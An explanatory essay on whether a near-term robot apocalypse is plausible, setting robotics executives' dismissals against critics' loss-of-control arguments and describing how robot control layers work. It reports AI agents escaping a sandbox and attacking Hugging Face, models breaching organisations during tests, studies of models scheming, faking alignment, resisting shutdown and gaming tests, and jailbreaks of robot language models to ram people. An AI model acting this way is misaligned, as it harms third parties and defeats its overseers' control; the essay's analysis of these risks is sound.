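# Is a near-term "robot apocalypse" plausible? The arguments of robotics executives and their critics

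## What a robot apocalypse would be, and how today's robots are controlled

"Robot apocalypse" is a popular phrase for a catastrophe in which physical robots act against human control on a scale societies cannot reverse. Robotics executives tend to dismiss the idea, while some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) warn that humans could lose control of advanced systems within years. The dispute here concerns the near term, meaning up to the end of 2031.

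The fear of a robot apocalypse is as old as the word "robot", which Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced when it opened in January 1921. The word comes from *robota*, the Czech term for the labour a serf owed his lord. By the play's last act, the robots have killed every human but one.

The question is back in the newspapers in late 2026 because humanoid robots are going into production just as the general AI models that write software and answer questions have begun to control robots. Humanoids have a roughly human upper body and arms, mounted on legs or wheels. Alexander (2026), in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, reported that Tesla says it has begun making its Optimus humanoid on a former car line, and that Agility Robotics, which makes the two-legged robot Digit, had just listed on Nasdaq. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported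 that OpenAI broke up its separate robotics team in the autumn and moved the researchers into its main research group. At the start of the year they had expected to build robot control on a video-generating model, but the company's general models, including its flagship GPT-6 Astra, turned out to be able to control robots directly.

If the same model runs the chatbot and the robot, worries about the chatbot also apply to the robot, and there were many. OpenAI had already had to contain AI agents (models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps) that escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold them. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned publicly that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on keeping AI under control, replied that Coxon was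 right about what they believe. In *AI-chefer slog alarm om menneskeheden*, an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., Andersen (2026) presented these statements alongside a forecast from an unnamed Ukrainian official and weapons developer, and asked whether a Terminator scenario was close.

The pairing is a bit loose. Coxon wrote about systems that could hack anything and acquire power and resources, and the passages Andersen quotes do not mention robots. The official expects remote-controlled humanoids at the front in five years and AI in charge of them in about ten, around 2036, which is outside the near term.

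### Sorting the outcomes

The phrase "robot apocalypse" causes much of the confusion because it covers everything from a minor injury to the end of human history. It helps to separate the outcomes by scale and by cause. The scale can be a single injury, many incidents, a catastrophe, or a permanent loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers a usable threshold for "catastrophe": several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. For cause, Chin distinguishes accident from misuse, and also asks whether a risk comes from humans, AIs or both. Combining these distinctions gives three causes: an accident, a human who means harm, and an AI system that pursues its own aims.

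| | Accident | Human misuse | An AI system's own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One injury** | A humanoid loses control at a show and hits someone | An attacker tricks a commercial robot into ramming a person | No known case |
| **Many incidents** | Injuries rise at workplaces that bring in AI-controlled robots | Armies use AI-controlled drones to kill | AI agents escape their sandbox (software only) |
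| **Catastrophe** | AI advice turns a minor military clash into a major war | An attacker makes a biological weapon with AI help (no robot needed) | Robots turn on people and kill millions before anyone stops them (fiction) |
| **Permanent loss of control** | Economies and states drift away from what people want | A small group seizes power with the help of robots | Takeover, as in *R.U.R.* |

The top of the accident column is based on real events, though the evidence is limited. An Arabic-language news report, الوكيل الإخباري's *هل تتحول الروبوتات البشرية إلى خطر في العمل؟*, describes clips of humanoids losing control during performances or bumping into people, but says nobody had recorded a death or serious incident. For robots in general, *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites several reports that industrial injuries increased after AI-controlled machines were introduced.

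Perlo and colleagues also cite research showing that users can "jailbreak" the language models inside commercial four-legged robots and driving assistants, which means using prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. A malicious user could then make the machine carry explosives or run into someone. Drones designed to kill don't need to be jailbroken to do harm, but Perlo and colleagues add that fully autonomous military robots were not yet in wide use in combat when they wrote.

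The lower rows of the table list fears and arguments. Flemming Splidsboel, a senior researcher at the Danish Institute for International Studies whom Andersen interviewed, worries about a war that starts by escalation. He thinks armed humanoids might kill civilians by mistake, but he does not expect them to turn on their makers. He is more nervous about AI in military decision-making, where a simple situation could escalate too fast. Perlo and colleagues raise the possibility of a coup with robots, as the extreme end of a process in which the owners of robots need other people's labour less and less.

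No real robot belongs in the right-hand column. This is only slightly reassuring, because a takeover could happen without any smaller precedent among robots. The table shows how easily people can seem to disagree when they are talking about different things. An engineer who calls the robot apocalypse absurd and a safety inspector who expects more crushed hands may agree about every cell.

### Losing control without anyone gaining it

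The bottom row needs more care, because "loss of control" has at least two meanings. It usually means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter to them. Takeover is the form in which AI systems gain lasting power over people. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and found that most discussions concern takeover by a very capable, misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those that people intended. They also found that hardly anyone had defined control before describing its loss.

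Their own definition starts from the people and leaves the machine aside. To be in control is to be able to set plausibly attainable goals, ones that are not a foregone conclusion, and to reach them reliably. They think this takes four things:

- People must be able to set goals, and to change them later.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the authors call requisite variety, a term from cybernetics.
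- The parts of the system must pull in roughly the same direction.

Each of these can fail without any AI intending it or benefiting from it. Suppose a city's food passes through warehouses full of robots, and a faulty update makes them misreport what is on the shelves. The managers can still switch off any robot, but they cannot get food to the shops because their sensing has failed. If nobody remembers how to run the warehouses by hand, their spare capacity has gone too. The managers have then lost control of the city's food supply, even though they can still shut down the robots. Conversely, Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without direct control over AI systems.

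The definition is so broad that, as the paper accepts, losses of control have been possible for a long time. A bad enough computer outage at a bank would seem to meet it. It is therefore a poor test for an apocalypse unless one also asks how severe the loss is and how long it lasts, two measures the paper takes from earlier work by Stix and others. The argument does imply, however, that people won't necessarily stay in charge just because robots have no wish to rule. It also allows for a slow loss of control. In one version, which the paper credits to Kulveit and others, economies, cultures and states drift step by step out of line with human preferences until people can no longer influence the outcome. This version belongs in the accident column of the table and is nothing like the sudden revolt that "robot apocalypse" brings to mind.

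They add that control always belongs to a particular person or group, at a particular level. A shift manager can lose control of one robot while the firm keeps control of the warehouse. After a successful coup using robots, only the plotters would be in control.

### From "bring me the cup" to a moving arm

Whether people can correct or stop a robot depends on how its control works, which its shape doesn't reveal. "Humanoid is just the shape," Kenneth Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, and engineers can program that shape in many ways. A common recent design stacks several layers of software, which differ greatly in speed and in how much of their activity a person can see. For example, the owner of a humanoid in a kitchen might say "bring me the cup".

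**The planner** breaks the request into steps: find the cup, walk to the counter, grasp the cup, carry it, and hand it over. It is often a large language model that also takes in camera images. Some planners write code instead. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), a general model had to make a small robot press a lift button. Without being asked, it wrote a short, reusable program that steered the robot using camera feedback.

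Planners of this kind are slow. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had the model guide a simulated robot's walk. Thirty seconds of motion took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or roughly two and three-quarter hours. The simulator froze the physics during every call, without which the robot would have fallen long before the second answer.

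This layer is the easiest for a person to follow. The owner can change the request, a developer can read the plan or program before it runs, and the company that hosts the model can cut it off. OpenAI's Control Room system ends a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to Alexander. Though quick for a chatbot, that is slow for a robot holding a kettle. Cutting the network connection also stops at least the planner, because large models run on remote servers and the robot needs a constant link to them, as Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University points out in Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). Shi still sees a place for small models on the robot's own computer, and those could keep running without the link.

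**The learned policy** turns an instruction such as "grasp the cup" into movement. It is often a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Perlo and colleagues explain that the network predicts the next piece of a movement much as a language model predicts the next piece of a text. In *CLIFT* (2026), a study with the Unitree G1 humanoid, the policy sets target angles for the arm and hand joints, and a speed and heading for the legs. It plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, and plans again only when that movement is finished.

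A person has less control here because the output is a stream of numbers, not a readable plan, and a new instruction that arrives mid-chunk would have to wait for the chunk to end. Developers can retrain the policy, or an operator can override it and take control.

A planner and a policy can also share control of a robot. In one of the Galbot Team's set-ups, GPT-6 Astra reviewed each movement that a smaller vision-language-action model proposed, and could accept or replace it. Across 50 trials of two-armed handling tasks, 85.6% of the executed steps came from the smaller model and the rest from Astra. So even when a well-known general model is said to run a robot, most of the movements may come from a smaller model.

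**The motor controllers** turn targets into commands for each joint and keep the robot upright. In *CLIFT*, the G1's controller is itself a learned program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). Motor controllers have to react far faster than a human could, so people control them mainly by setting limits on speed and force in advance. The division of work between this layer and the one above may change. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes Google DeepMind's aim as whole-body control "from feet to fingertips", which suggests a larger role for learned models in balance and gait.

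**The safety controller** in a conventional industrial robot is separate from the other control systems. It is a simple circuit or small computer that monitors a few quantities, such as joint speed or the distance to the nearest person, and halts the motors when one of them crosses a limit or when somebody presses the emergency stop. Engineers keep it simple so that they can check it thoroughly, but this means it can't recognize objects. If the robot gently hands a child a cup of bleach, every reading is normal and the controller doesn't intervene. Humanoid makers are adding stop buttons and collision sensing, according to الوكيل الإخباري, but the first international safety standard for humanoids is not due until about 2028. Two-legged robots are also harder to stop safely because they fall over without power.

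In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. The operator replaces the planner and usually the learned policy, while the robot still keeps its own balance. Developers use teleoperation to rescue stuck robots and to record demonstrations for training policies. It can also make a robot in a video look smarter than it is. Teleoperation keeps a human in charge, but that human could be an intruder who has taken over the connection.

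If the AI system in a 2026 robot had aims of its own, they would most plausibly be in the planner, which is the slowest layer and the one most dependent on a network connection. A clumsy grip starts in a lower layer, so good aims in the language model won't prevent it.

Opinions fall roughly into four camps. Robotics executives mostly dismiss the fear. Some critics, including some AI researchers, warn that people could quickly lose control. Other critics focus instead on deployment harm, meaning the injuries, misuse, lost privacy and lost jobs that follow from robots already on sale. And many roboticists, including Goldberg, think capable robots are a long way off. The camps disagree about how much physical skill robots have, how many there will be, whether people could still stop them, and what changes once they are armed.

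## Why robotics executives reject the fear

Robotics executives seldom set out a full argument against a robot takeover. They mostly give interviewers a few sentences on the subject before returning to their products. Together, though, their answers make a fairly good case. They argue, roughly, that a century of fiction has taught people to fear robots, while real machines have no desires and struggle with jobs a teenager could do. Engineers have made dangerous machines safe before, they say, and robot makers have every reason to do it again because nobody will buy a machine that frightens them. They add that warehouses can't find enough staff and that the work injures the people who do it. In their view, those who warn of catastrophe are guessing about the future, and some have a commercial motive.

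The executives' case combines six claims, some about takeover and others about accidents and misuse. A couple of them would not make the fear less justified even if they were true.

### Huang's "zero chance"

The bluntest dismissal came during an interview with Jensen Huang at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles, on 14 September 2026. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes chips for advanced AI models and sells computers and simulation software to robot makers. President Trump phoned during the interview, and Huang put him on speaker. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, reports that Trump said "The robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, Trump added that opposition to AI helps people who do not want America to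 succeed, perhaps including China, and Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir."

Two days earlier Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that the industry must slow the improvement of its models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed. The call matters for regulation because it shows where the president stands, but Trump offered no reason why robots would not take over. He talked about the wealth that data centres bring and conceded that "we have to be a little bit careful", according to Business Standard's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*.

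Huang's other remarks at the same event were more careful. Scribner reports that he praised Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, for his "great courage". Huang rejected predictions that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science", and said that AI companies should pause or slow down if they feel out of control. Days later he went further, calling such predictions irresponsible in an interview reported in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*. Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Promises Not to Kill Everybody Before 2030*, quotes him from that interview as saying there is "zero chance" that the world ends in 2030.

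If nobody can forecast AI's future scientifically, then nobody can show scientifically that the risk is zero. Huang may only have meant "very unlikely", as people usually do when they say "zero". The disagreement also depends heavily on the date. Coxon warned about the end of this decade, and Huang flatly disagrees with him about that. But Business Standard reports that one departing researcher put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and most of that risk could fall after 2030.

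Huang has been more cautious elsewhere. On Joe Rogan's podcast, he did not directly answer a question about Musk's estimate of a 20 per cent chance that AI could destroy humanity, according to TechSpot. He said the transition would be much less disruptive than many doomsayers predict, which is easier to defend than a claim of zero risk. By advising companies to stop if they feel out of control, he also implicitly concedes that an AI company could lose control. His advice relies on that company to notice and stop voluntarily.

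### A fear learned from fiction

Robert Playter became chief executive of Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot and the humanoid Atlas, in 2019 after decades at the company. According to the transcript of the 2023 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Robert Playter*, he traced the fear of robots to Čapek's play and said that fiction has "sort of taught" people to see a robot revolt as the logical progression. A Boston Dynamics summary of another interview more sharply describes robots taking over the world as "fantasies fueled by fear", but that wording may not be his.

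Huang has made the same complaint about politicians, telling Axios in July 2026 that Washington should stop letting "science fiction" about AI influence policy. According to TechRadar, he acknowledged on the podcast *No Priors* that many people grew up enjoying science fiction but called it unhelpful. An industry article, Electronic Design's *Relax, Robots aren't Coming for You* (2023), made the same argument and added that robots "aren't that advanced".

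Fiction plausibly explains why someone might flinch at a humanoid robot but not at a dishwasher. Its influence is also a good reason not to treat public alarm as evidence, since people who tell a pollster they fear a robot revolt might only be repeating what they saw in films. But this doesn't show that robots won't take over, because an idea people met in fiction can also be true. Moon landings and atomic bombs appeared in novels before they became real. Some of the warnings also have other origins. TechRadar notes that in 2023 scientists and technology leaders signed an open letter that put extinction from AI alongside nuclear war as a risk to society. Anyone who disagrees with the signatories has to explain what is wrong with their reasons.

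Some of the fear may come from how robots look as well as from films. Grace Brown, who runs Andromeda Robotics and spends much of her time around humanoids, wrote in February that most of them are "militant, aggressively masculine, and plain creepy-looking", and named Tesla's Optimus as an example (Brown, 2026, *I’m a 25-year-old founder who loves robots*). Her complaint is about whether people will feel comfortable sharing a room with a robot, and a friendlier face would help with that without making the robot any safer.

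Some roboticists have also avoided discussing the subject, leaving it to films. For an older Business Insider article, *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse*, a reporter approached four prominent people in robotics about a robot takeover, and all four declined to talk. A fifth person said on background that people in the field feared losing credibility and thought someone had already explained the matter well enough.

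### Machines that want nothing

Playter answered the takeover question most directly in PwC's *Boston Dynamics wants to change the world with its state-of-the-art robots*, an undated interview from about 2023. He said robots "are not in charge and don't have their own sense of agency". If that is true and stays true, no robot will seize power for itself. But people could still use robots to seize power, and a machine with no will of its own would be ideal for that purpose.

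Whether it stays true depends on the software. Playter was talking about machines like Spot, which customers mostly send round industrial sites to read gauges and take thermal images. When Fridman brought up consciousness, Playter said he didn't spend much time thinking about it. He also said he didn't know much about large language models, which he took to be "a very elaborate word completion". In 2023 these models had little to do with how his robots moved, so he hardly needed to know about them. By late 2026 general models could plan a robot's actions and write the code to carry them out.

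"Agency" is also ambiguous. It can mean having experiences and wishes, or it can mean pursuing a goal by whatever steps lead there. A chess program has agency only in the second sense, but it can still beat a person. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats* summarises academic work on how AI could endanger humanity without consciousness or any desire to dominate. In one scenario, companies and armies under competitive pressure let AI systems make more and more decisions, until the people who used to decide no longer can. And in the summer of 2026, as Tangermann recalls, AI models hacked into outside companies without their makers' knowledge. Those models had no bodies, and the hacking is worrying even if they had no feelings. To rule out takeover, Playter would have to show that robots won't pursue goals in ways their owners never approved. That depends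 on how developers train AI models, so experience with building robot legs isn't enough to show it.

Some executives don't describe their products as tools. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Figure AI founder and CEO Brett Adcock*, quotes Adcock, who founded and runs the humanoid maker Figure, as saying, "We're building a new species here." Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, had put the phrase to him, and Adcock agreed and repeated it, so it is weaker evidence of what Adcock believes than the headline implies. Still, a head of a company who wanted the public to think of humanoids as tools would have rejected the phrase.

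IBTimes UK reports that in January 2026 Musk wrote that Grok, the AI model from his company xAI, is "solid as a rock" compared with others, and listed its goals as curiosity about deeper truth and an appreciation of beauty. Musk says his AI is safe because its aims are good, whereas Playter says robots are safe because they have none. If a model like Grok ever ran Optimus, the two claims couldn't both be true of that robot. Musk's claim also needs different evidence from Playter's, namely that Grok has these goals and will keep them as it becomes more capable. His post on X doesn't provide that evidence.

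### Robots that can barely do the job

Playter said in the PwC interview that he reminds people "that the robots are not nearly as smart" as in the films. Amanda McMaster, who succeeded him as interim chief executive of Boston Dynamics, points out in her article *Boston Dynamics CEO* (30 June 2026) that language models learned from the whole internet, while robots have no such collection of data about the physical world. She says they lack information about how much an object weighs, how hard to grip it and whether it will break. In Business Insider's *Relax, humanoid robots aren't coming for your job just yet* (2023), Jeff Cardenas, the head of the humanoid maker Apptronik, likewise said that robots could do only a fraction of what people can.

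Of the six claims, this one best supports the executives' case about the near term, because it addresses takeover and people can test it. A catastrophe of the kind in *R.U.R.* needs robots that can fight, repair one another and keep power stations running without people. If robots still can't reliably pick up an unfamiliar object in 2031, such a catastrophe won't happen by then, whatever goals their software has.

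But the argument that robots are too clumsy to fear gets weaker as robots improve, and the executives who make it are paid to improve them. Cardenas expected the technology to advance quickly over five years, which means by 2028. McMaster wrote in the same article that robots can now learn overnight what used to take engineers months of programming and testing. Robots can improve quickly and still be clumsy today, but her reassurance gets weaker every year that her company does well. David Reger, the head of the German company Neura Robotics, expects robots to take over every physical task in two to five years, according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. An executive who shares that view can't also tell the public to relax because robots are clumsy. Reger's forecast is a sales pitch, though, and many specialists disagree with it. When organisers of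 a robotics conference in China staged a debate on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050, the vast majority of the thousands present voted no, Nautilus reports.

The claim also assumes that the danger must come through the robots' hands. Huang's version is broader because it concerns intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* reports that he neither expects an all-powerful "god AI" to arrive "next week" nor wants one. If people wanted to take things to that level, he said, "we should just stop everything". He doesn't deny that some AI would be too dangerous to build, but he thinks it is far away, a forecast that people who warn of catastrophe dispute.

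### Engineers have made machines safe before

Playter's best argument, which he made to Fridman, is that "humanity has figured out how to make machines safe," with the help of regulators and certification rules. Lifts and power presses killed people until engineers and inspectors made them safe, and a robot is another heavy machine with moving parts. He also thought that physical work is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a robot has moved a box, while it is hard to know how to check a chatbot's answer to a theoretical question. Fridman added that even a superintelligent AI would be less frightening in a robot than in the digital world, because people know how to deal with physical things.

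If this held for the robots of 2031, it would deal with most accidents and some of the misuse. It would also make takeover harder, because people would have more chance to notice that something was wrong. But Playter himself acknowledged the main limit, which is that nobody has the same experience with software that can spread around the world, and people still need to develop safety protocols for it. In 2023 he could treat the robot and the language model as separate problems, but a robot that runs on a general AI model has both, and a faulty update can reach a whole fleet at once. The physical check would also miss a robot that does a harmful task well, because it only catches robots that fail at their tasks.

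McMaster proposes functional safety in hardware, meaning devices that keep a robot from hurting the people around it, and "ethical guardrails" in the software that makes the robot's decisions. Functional safety is established engineering, but ethical guardrails are much less established. Perlo and colleagues, for example, cite research in which users could jailbreak commercial robots even though the robots ran on language models with their own safety rules.

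The head of OpenMind, a company that makes open-source robot software, wrote in Fortune (2025) that, as a safeguard, its robots download fixed rules such as Asimov's Laws of Robotics from the Ethereum blockchain when they start up. The blockchain is a public ledger that is very hard to alter, so anyone can check what the rules are. But it cannot make a robot obey them, and in many of Asimov's stories robots obey the laws and still go wrong. He also acknowledged that an attacker anywhere in the world could get a hacked household robot to open the front door from inside, or make a delivery robot attack the customer.

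Damion Shelton, chief executive of Agility Robotics in 2023 and its chairman by March 2026, is the most candid executive on safety. Testifying to a US Senate subcommittee that month, he conceded that "safety often lags behind technical ability", as self-driving vehicles had shown (Shelton, 2026, *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*). Agility therefore gathers experience in controlled workplaces and works with Boston Dynamics and others on safety standards before its robots go anywhere less predictable. Shelton said the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". This is sensible, but he is also admitting that the public can't yet take such an argument for granted.

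Shelton also told the senators about a security flaw in a Chinese humanoid sold in the United States for less than $20,000. Researchers had found that an intruder could take over the robot remotely, and that it continuously sent operating data to a distant server. Shelton competes with the company that makes the robot, which is a reason to check his claims. He relied on two papers by security researchers, so the claims can be checked without depending on his word.

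The flaw also weakens the claim that makers control safety, because a maker's good intentions don't help much once an intruder has control. Makers also have limited control over whether their robots are armed. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots, and it persuaded five other companies, including Agility and the Chinese firm Unitree, to sign an open letter against weaponisation. Playter told PwC that videos online already show how easily people can attach a weapon to a mobile robot, and concluded that the industry needs regulation as well as promises. The letter binds only its signatories, so it doesn't stop a buyer from attaching a gun to a robot or another manufacturer from seeking military contracts.

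Executives have a strong incentive to be careful. "The industry that we're hoping to build only exists if people trust robots," Playter said. This incentive probably works quite well for warehouse injuries, because customers see them and know whose robot was involved. It works less well for a rare disaster, since a company could cut corners on safety for years and sell plenty of robots before anything happened. Competition also discourages caution. McMaster and Shelton both ask for rigorous safety work, and both warn in the same statements that America could lose the robot industry to China.

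Huang trusts society to supply the safeguards that robot makers don't. In June he said that people once portrayed cars as killers of children, and that the world then adapted by building pavements and crossings and by stopping children from playing in the street (Fortune, 2026). The comparison works for harms small enough to learn from. If a robot crushes someone's hand, the factory can put up a fence the next day. An irreversible catastrophe is different because society could not recover and then add safeguards.

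### Work that people don't want

Executives are most comfortable arguing that robots do work that is bad for people or that employers can't find enough workers to do. Cardenas talks about "the dull, the dirty, and the dangerous". McMaster calls the fear of losing jobs "a legitimate concern", but says that the best uses of her company's robots spare people repetitive or backbreaking work. Shelton said in 2023 that there weren't enough workers for the jobs his robots do, and that the shortage threatened those businesses far more than any fear about replacement.

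The evidence only partly supports this argument. Shelton told the Senate that official projections show more than a million vacancies a year for manual warehouse work. Business Insider had put the figure at about a million over a decade, a tenfold difference. Even the larger number doesn't measure a shortage, because an opening appears every time someone quits, and Shelton says turnover in these jobs is high. He also pointed out that Amazon employed about 88,000 people in 2012, when it bought the robot maker Kiva, and then hired another 1.4 million over 13 years while it deployed more than a million robots. This shows that a fast-growing company can add both robots and people, but not what Amazon would have done without the robots or what happens at a company that isn't growing.

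Even if the executives are right about all of it, they have answered only a worry about jobs, which is one of the harms of robots now on sale, and have not addressed whether people could lose control of robots. Their argument can still matter to someone who thinks that risk is small, since large benefits can justify a small risk, but it does not show how small the risk is.

The argument that robots will fill gaps in the workforce may even help the critics a little. The better robots fill those gaps, the less their owners depend on other people, and that independence is what would make the coup imagined by Perlo and colleagues possible.

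### Something to sell

Huang repeatedly questioned the motives of people who warn about AI in 2026. In May he said that some chief executives who warn of an AI apocalypse have a "God complex" (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). In July he told Axios that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage". In September, discussing the alarm about AI and cybersecurity, he said that the industry was about to launch products and asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" (Axios, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*).

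This argument may have some merit. Strict rules can shut out small competitors, and critics have said that the campaigns by Anthropic and OpenAI could entrench their position. Warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful. An insider's incentives matter a good deal when the only evidence for a warning is that the insider believes it.

The explanation fits some people better than others. Coxon gave up his job to issue his warning, and Huang praised him for it. Amodei and Altman have called for slower progress on the products that bring in their money, and if this is advertising, it would lose them money if anyone acted on it. A motive also doesn't make a statement false, just as burglars are a real danger even though alarm companies profit from warning people about them.

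The same test applies to Huang. Nvidia had a market value of about $5 trillion in June 2026, according to Fortune, and Scribner notes that the company has an enormous stake in AI's continued success. Playter, McMaster and Shelton have had robots to sell. A stake in the outcome doesn't refute either side's claims, but it is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker. Readers can check the warnings against records of what AI models did when they broke into other companies, and the reassurances against tests of what robots can do and whether people can stop them.

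Huang also argues that the warnings do harm, whatever the motives behind them. He told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI is the greater danger. Ma reports his concern that apocalyptic talk can cause shortages of critical workers, and in the Tom's Hardware article he calls the "doomer narrative" extremely hurtful. He could be right that frightened people make bad career choices. But whether a warning does harm depends largely on whether it is true, because a justified warning can also scare people away.

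### The same debate in 2015

Many of these arguments are at least a decade old. Fortune (2015) divided opinion into two camps. Stephen Hawking thought that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because machines could redesign themselves far faster than humans evolve. Musk compared the research to "summoning the demon", and gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which supports research on the dangers of new technology. Technologists and economists in the other camp replied that fear of technology was old, and that new machines had always created more jobs than they destroyed. They said robots would work alongside people and free them from drudgery. Fortune reported that machines also lacked creativity and common sense, and would for the foreseeable future.

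An executive could give most of those answers today. The one about common sense has held up least well, at least for software. General AI models now write, program and plan well enough that executives point instead to robots' difficulty with weight, grip and fragile objects. Their claim about hands may hold up longer than the claim about common sense, but the people who made the earlier claim were confident too. No AI catastrophe followed the warnings in the next eleven years, but this is weak evidence against Hawking's warning, because he was talking about full artificial intelligence and set no date.

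Attacking the motives of people who give warnings makes more sense now than it did in 2015. The best-known of them then were Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and it would have been odd to accuse Hawking of trying to win business. By 2026 many of the best-known were building the technology themselves. They have better information than Hawking had but also more to gain, so their warnings deserve more attention and more checking.

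Building robots is not good evidence that an executive thinks they are safe. Musk warned about AI in 2015, has put the chance that it destroys humanity at 20 per cent, and agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. Yet he also runs xAI and Tesla, which makes the Optimus humanoid. This may be hypocrisy, or he may expect somebody to build these machines and prefer to do it himself.

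## The case that humans could lose control quickly

People who warn of a takeover mostly worry about software, and many of them give robots a minor part in the story. Telling them that robots drop things is therefore not much of an answer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies build AI agents that outdo people at most mental work, and some of these agents pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
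2. The agents have, or obtain, access to networks, money and people.
3. Through those people, and through machinery that already exists, they change things in the physical world.
4. They gain a lasting hold on power, which means that someone or something keeps the power plants, factories and repair shops running for them.

A sceptic can object that machines have no motive, software has no body, AI depends on people, and people would have time to react.

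Each step the argument needs also makes its conclusion less likely. If each of the four steps had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four happening would be about 6 per cent. Someone could find every step quite plausible and still think a takeover unlikely, although 6 per cent would be alarming for an outcome like this. Insiders share guesses about the real odds, which they call p(doom), but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine them and that people mean different things by "doom".

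Some researchers who take the danger seriously also criticize the argument. Chin complains that hardly anyone sets out, step by step, how today's systems could become a catastrophic threat. Dubber and Lazar (2025) similarly complain in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that writers on AI safety have shown that a catastrophe is conceivable without explaining how a system with the wrong aims would cause large-scale damage.

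### Aims that nobody chose

The argument above doesn't depend on machines resenting their owners, which is the fear executives are answering when they say that robots want nothing. Developers train an agent by rewarding successful attempts, rather than writing its aims line by line, and what it learns to pursue can differ from what they intended. For example, if a company rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes the tests, the agent may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests, since either earns the reward.

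Most aims are easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no interruptions. An agent whose aim is to win customers can't win any after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Dubber and Lazar trace the worry to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2012 that intelligence does not imply benevolence, and Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, would outsmart any attempt to contain it. Bostrom concluded that people must solve the control problem before they build one.

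*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites experimental studies in which models schemed, pretended to share their trainers' goals or resisted shutdown. Experimenters often construct these situations to find out whether such behaviour is possible, so the results don't show how common it would be in ordinary use. But they make it hard to claim that an AI system could never work against the people in charge of it.

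### The break-ins of 2026

More evidence came from accidents. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported these figures in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's scorer operated.

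At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The Hugging Face attack is a small example of the first two steps. The agents were in a test and were studying how it would score them, so their apparent aim was close to one OpenAI had given them, but they chose on their own to break into another company to pursue it. OpenAI was also slow to find out. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

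Other features of the incidents are less alarming. These agents were taking part in hacking tests, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how agents would act on ordinary tasks such as booking a flight. METR's account of their motive doesn't involve any plan for lasting power. OpenAI also regained control by containing the agents, and afterwards paused some of its training.

The break-ins are relevant to robots because they were failures of containment. If a leading AI company can't keep its agents inside a test environment, an ordinary warehouse's network may not hold them either. But the break-ins are almost no evidence of what robots could physically do. Getting into a server takes skill with text and code, which is where these models are strongest, and an agent that took over a fleet of humanoids would not make them any less clumsy.

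### Acting without a body

An AI agent can act in the physical world without a robot body by hiring people. People routinely carry out instructions from clients and managers they have never met, and an agent with money and an email account can send such instructions. Each worker might see only a part of the job that looks harmless. Pumps, power grids and vehicles also take commands over networks, so an agent that broke into the right system could control them without help from anyone on site.

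An AI system could even direct much of the economy while people still did all the physical work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe workers who wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system can watch and advise them in real time. They estimate that this could double each worker's output, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that output could double again as people whose office work AI had replaced moved into manual jobs. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten. The forum version of the paper suggests that this could happen within a few years.

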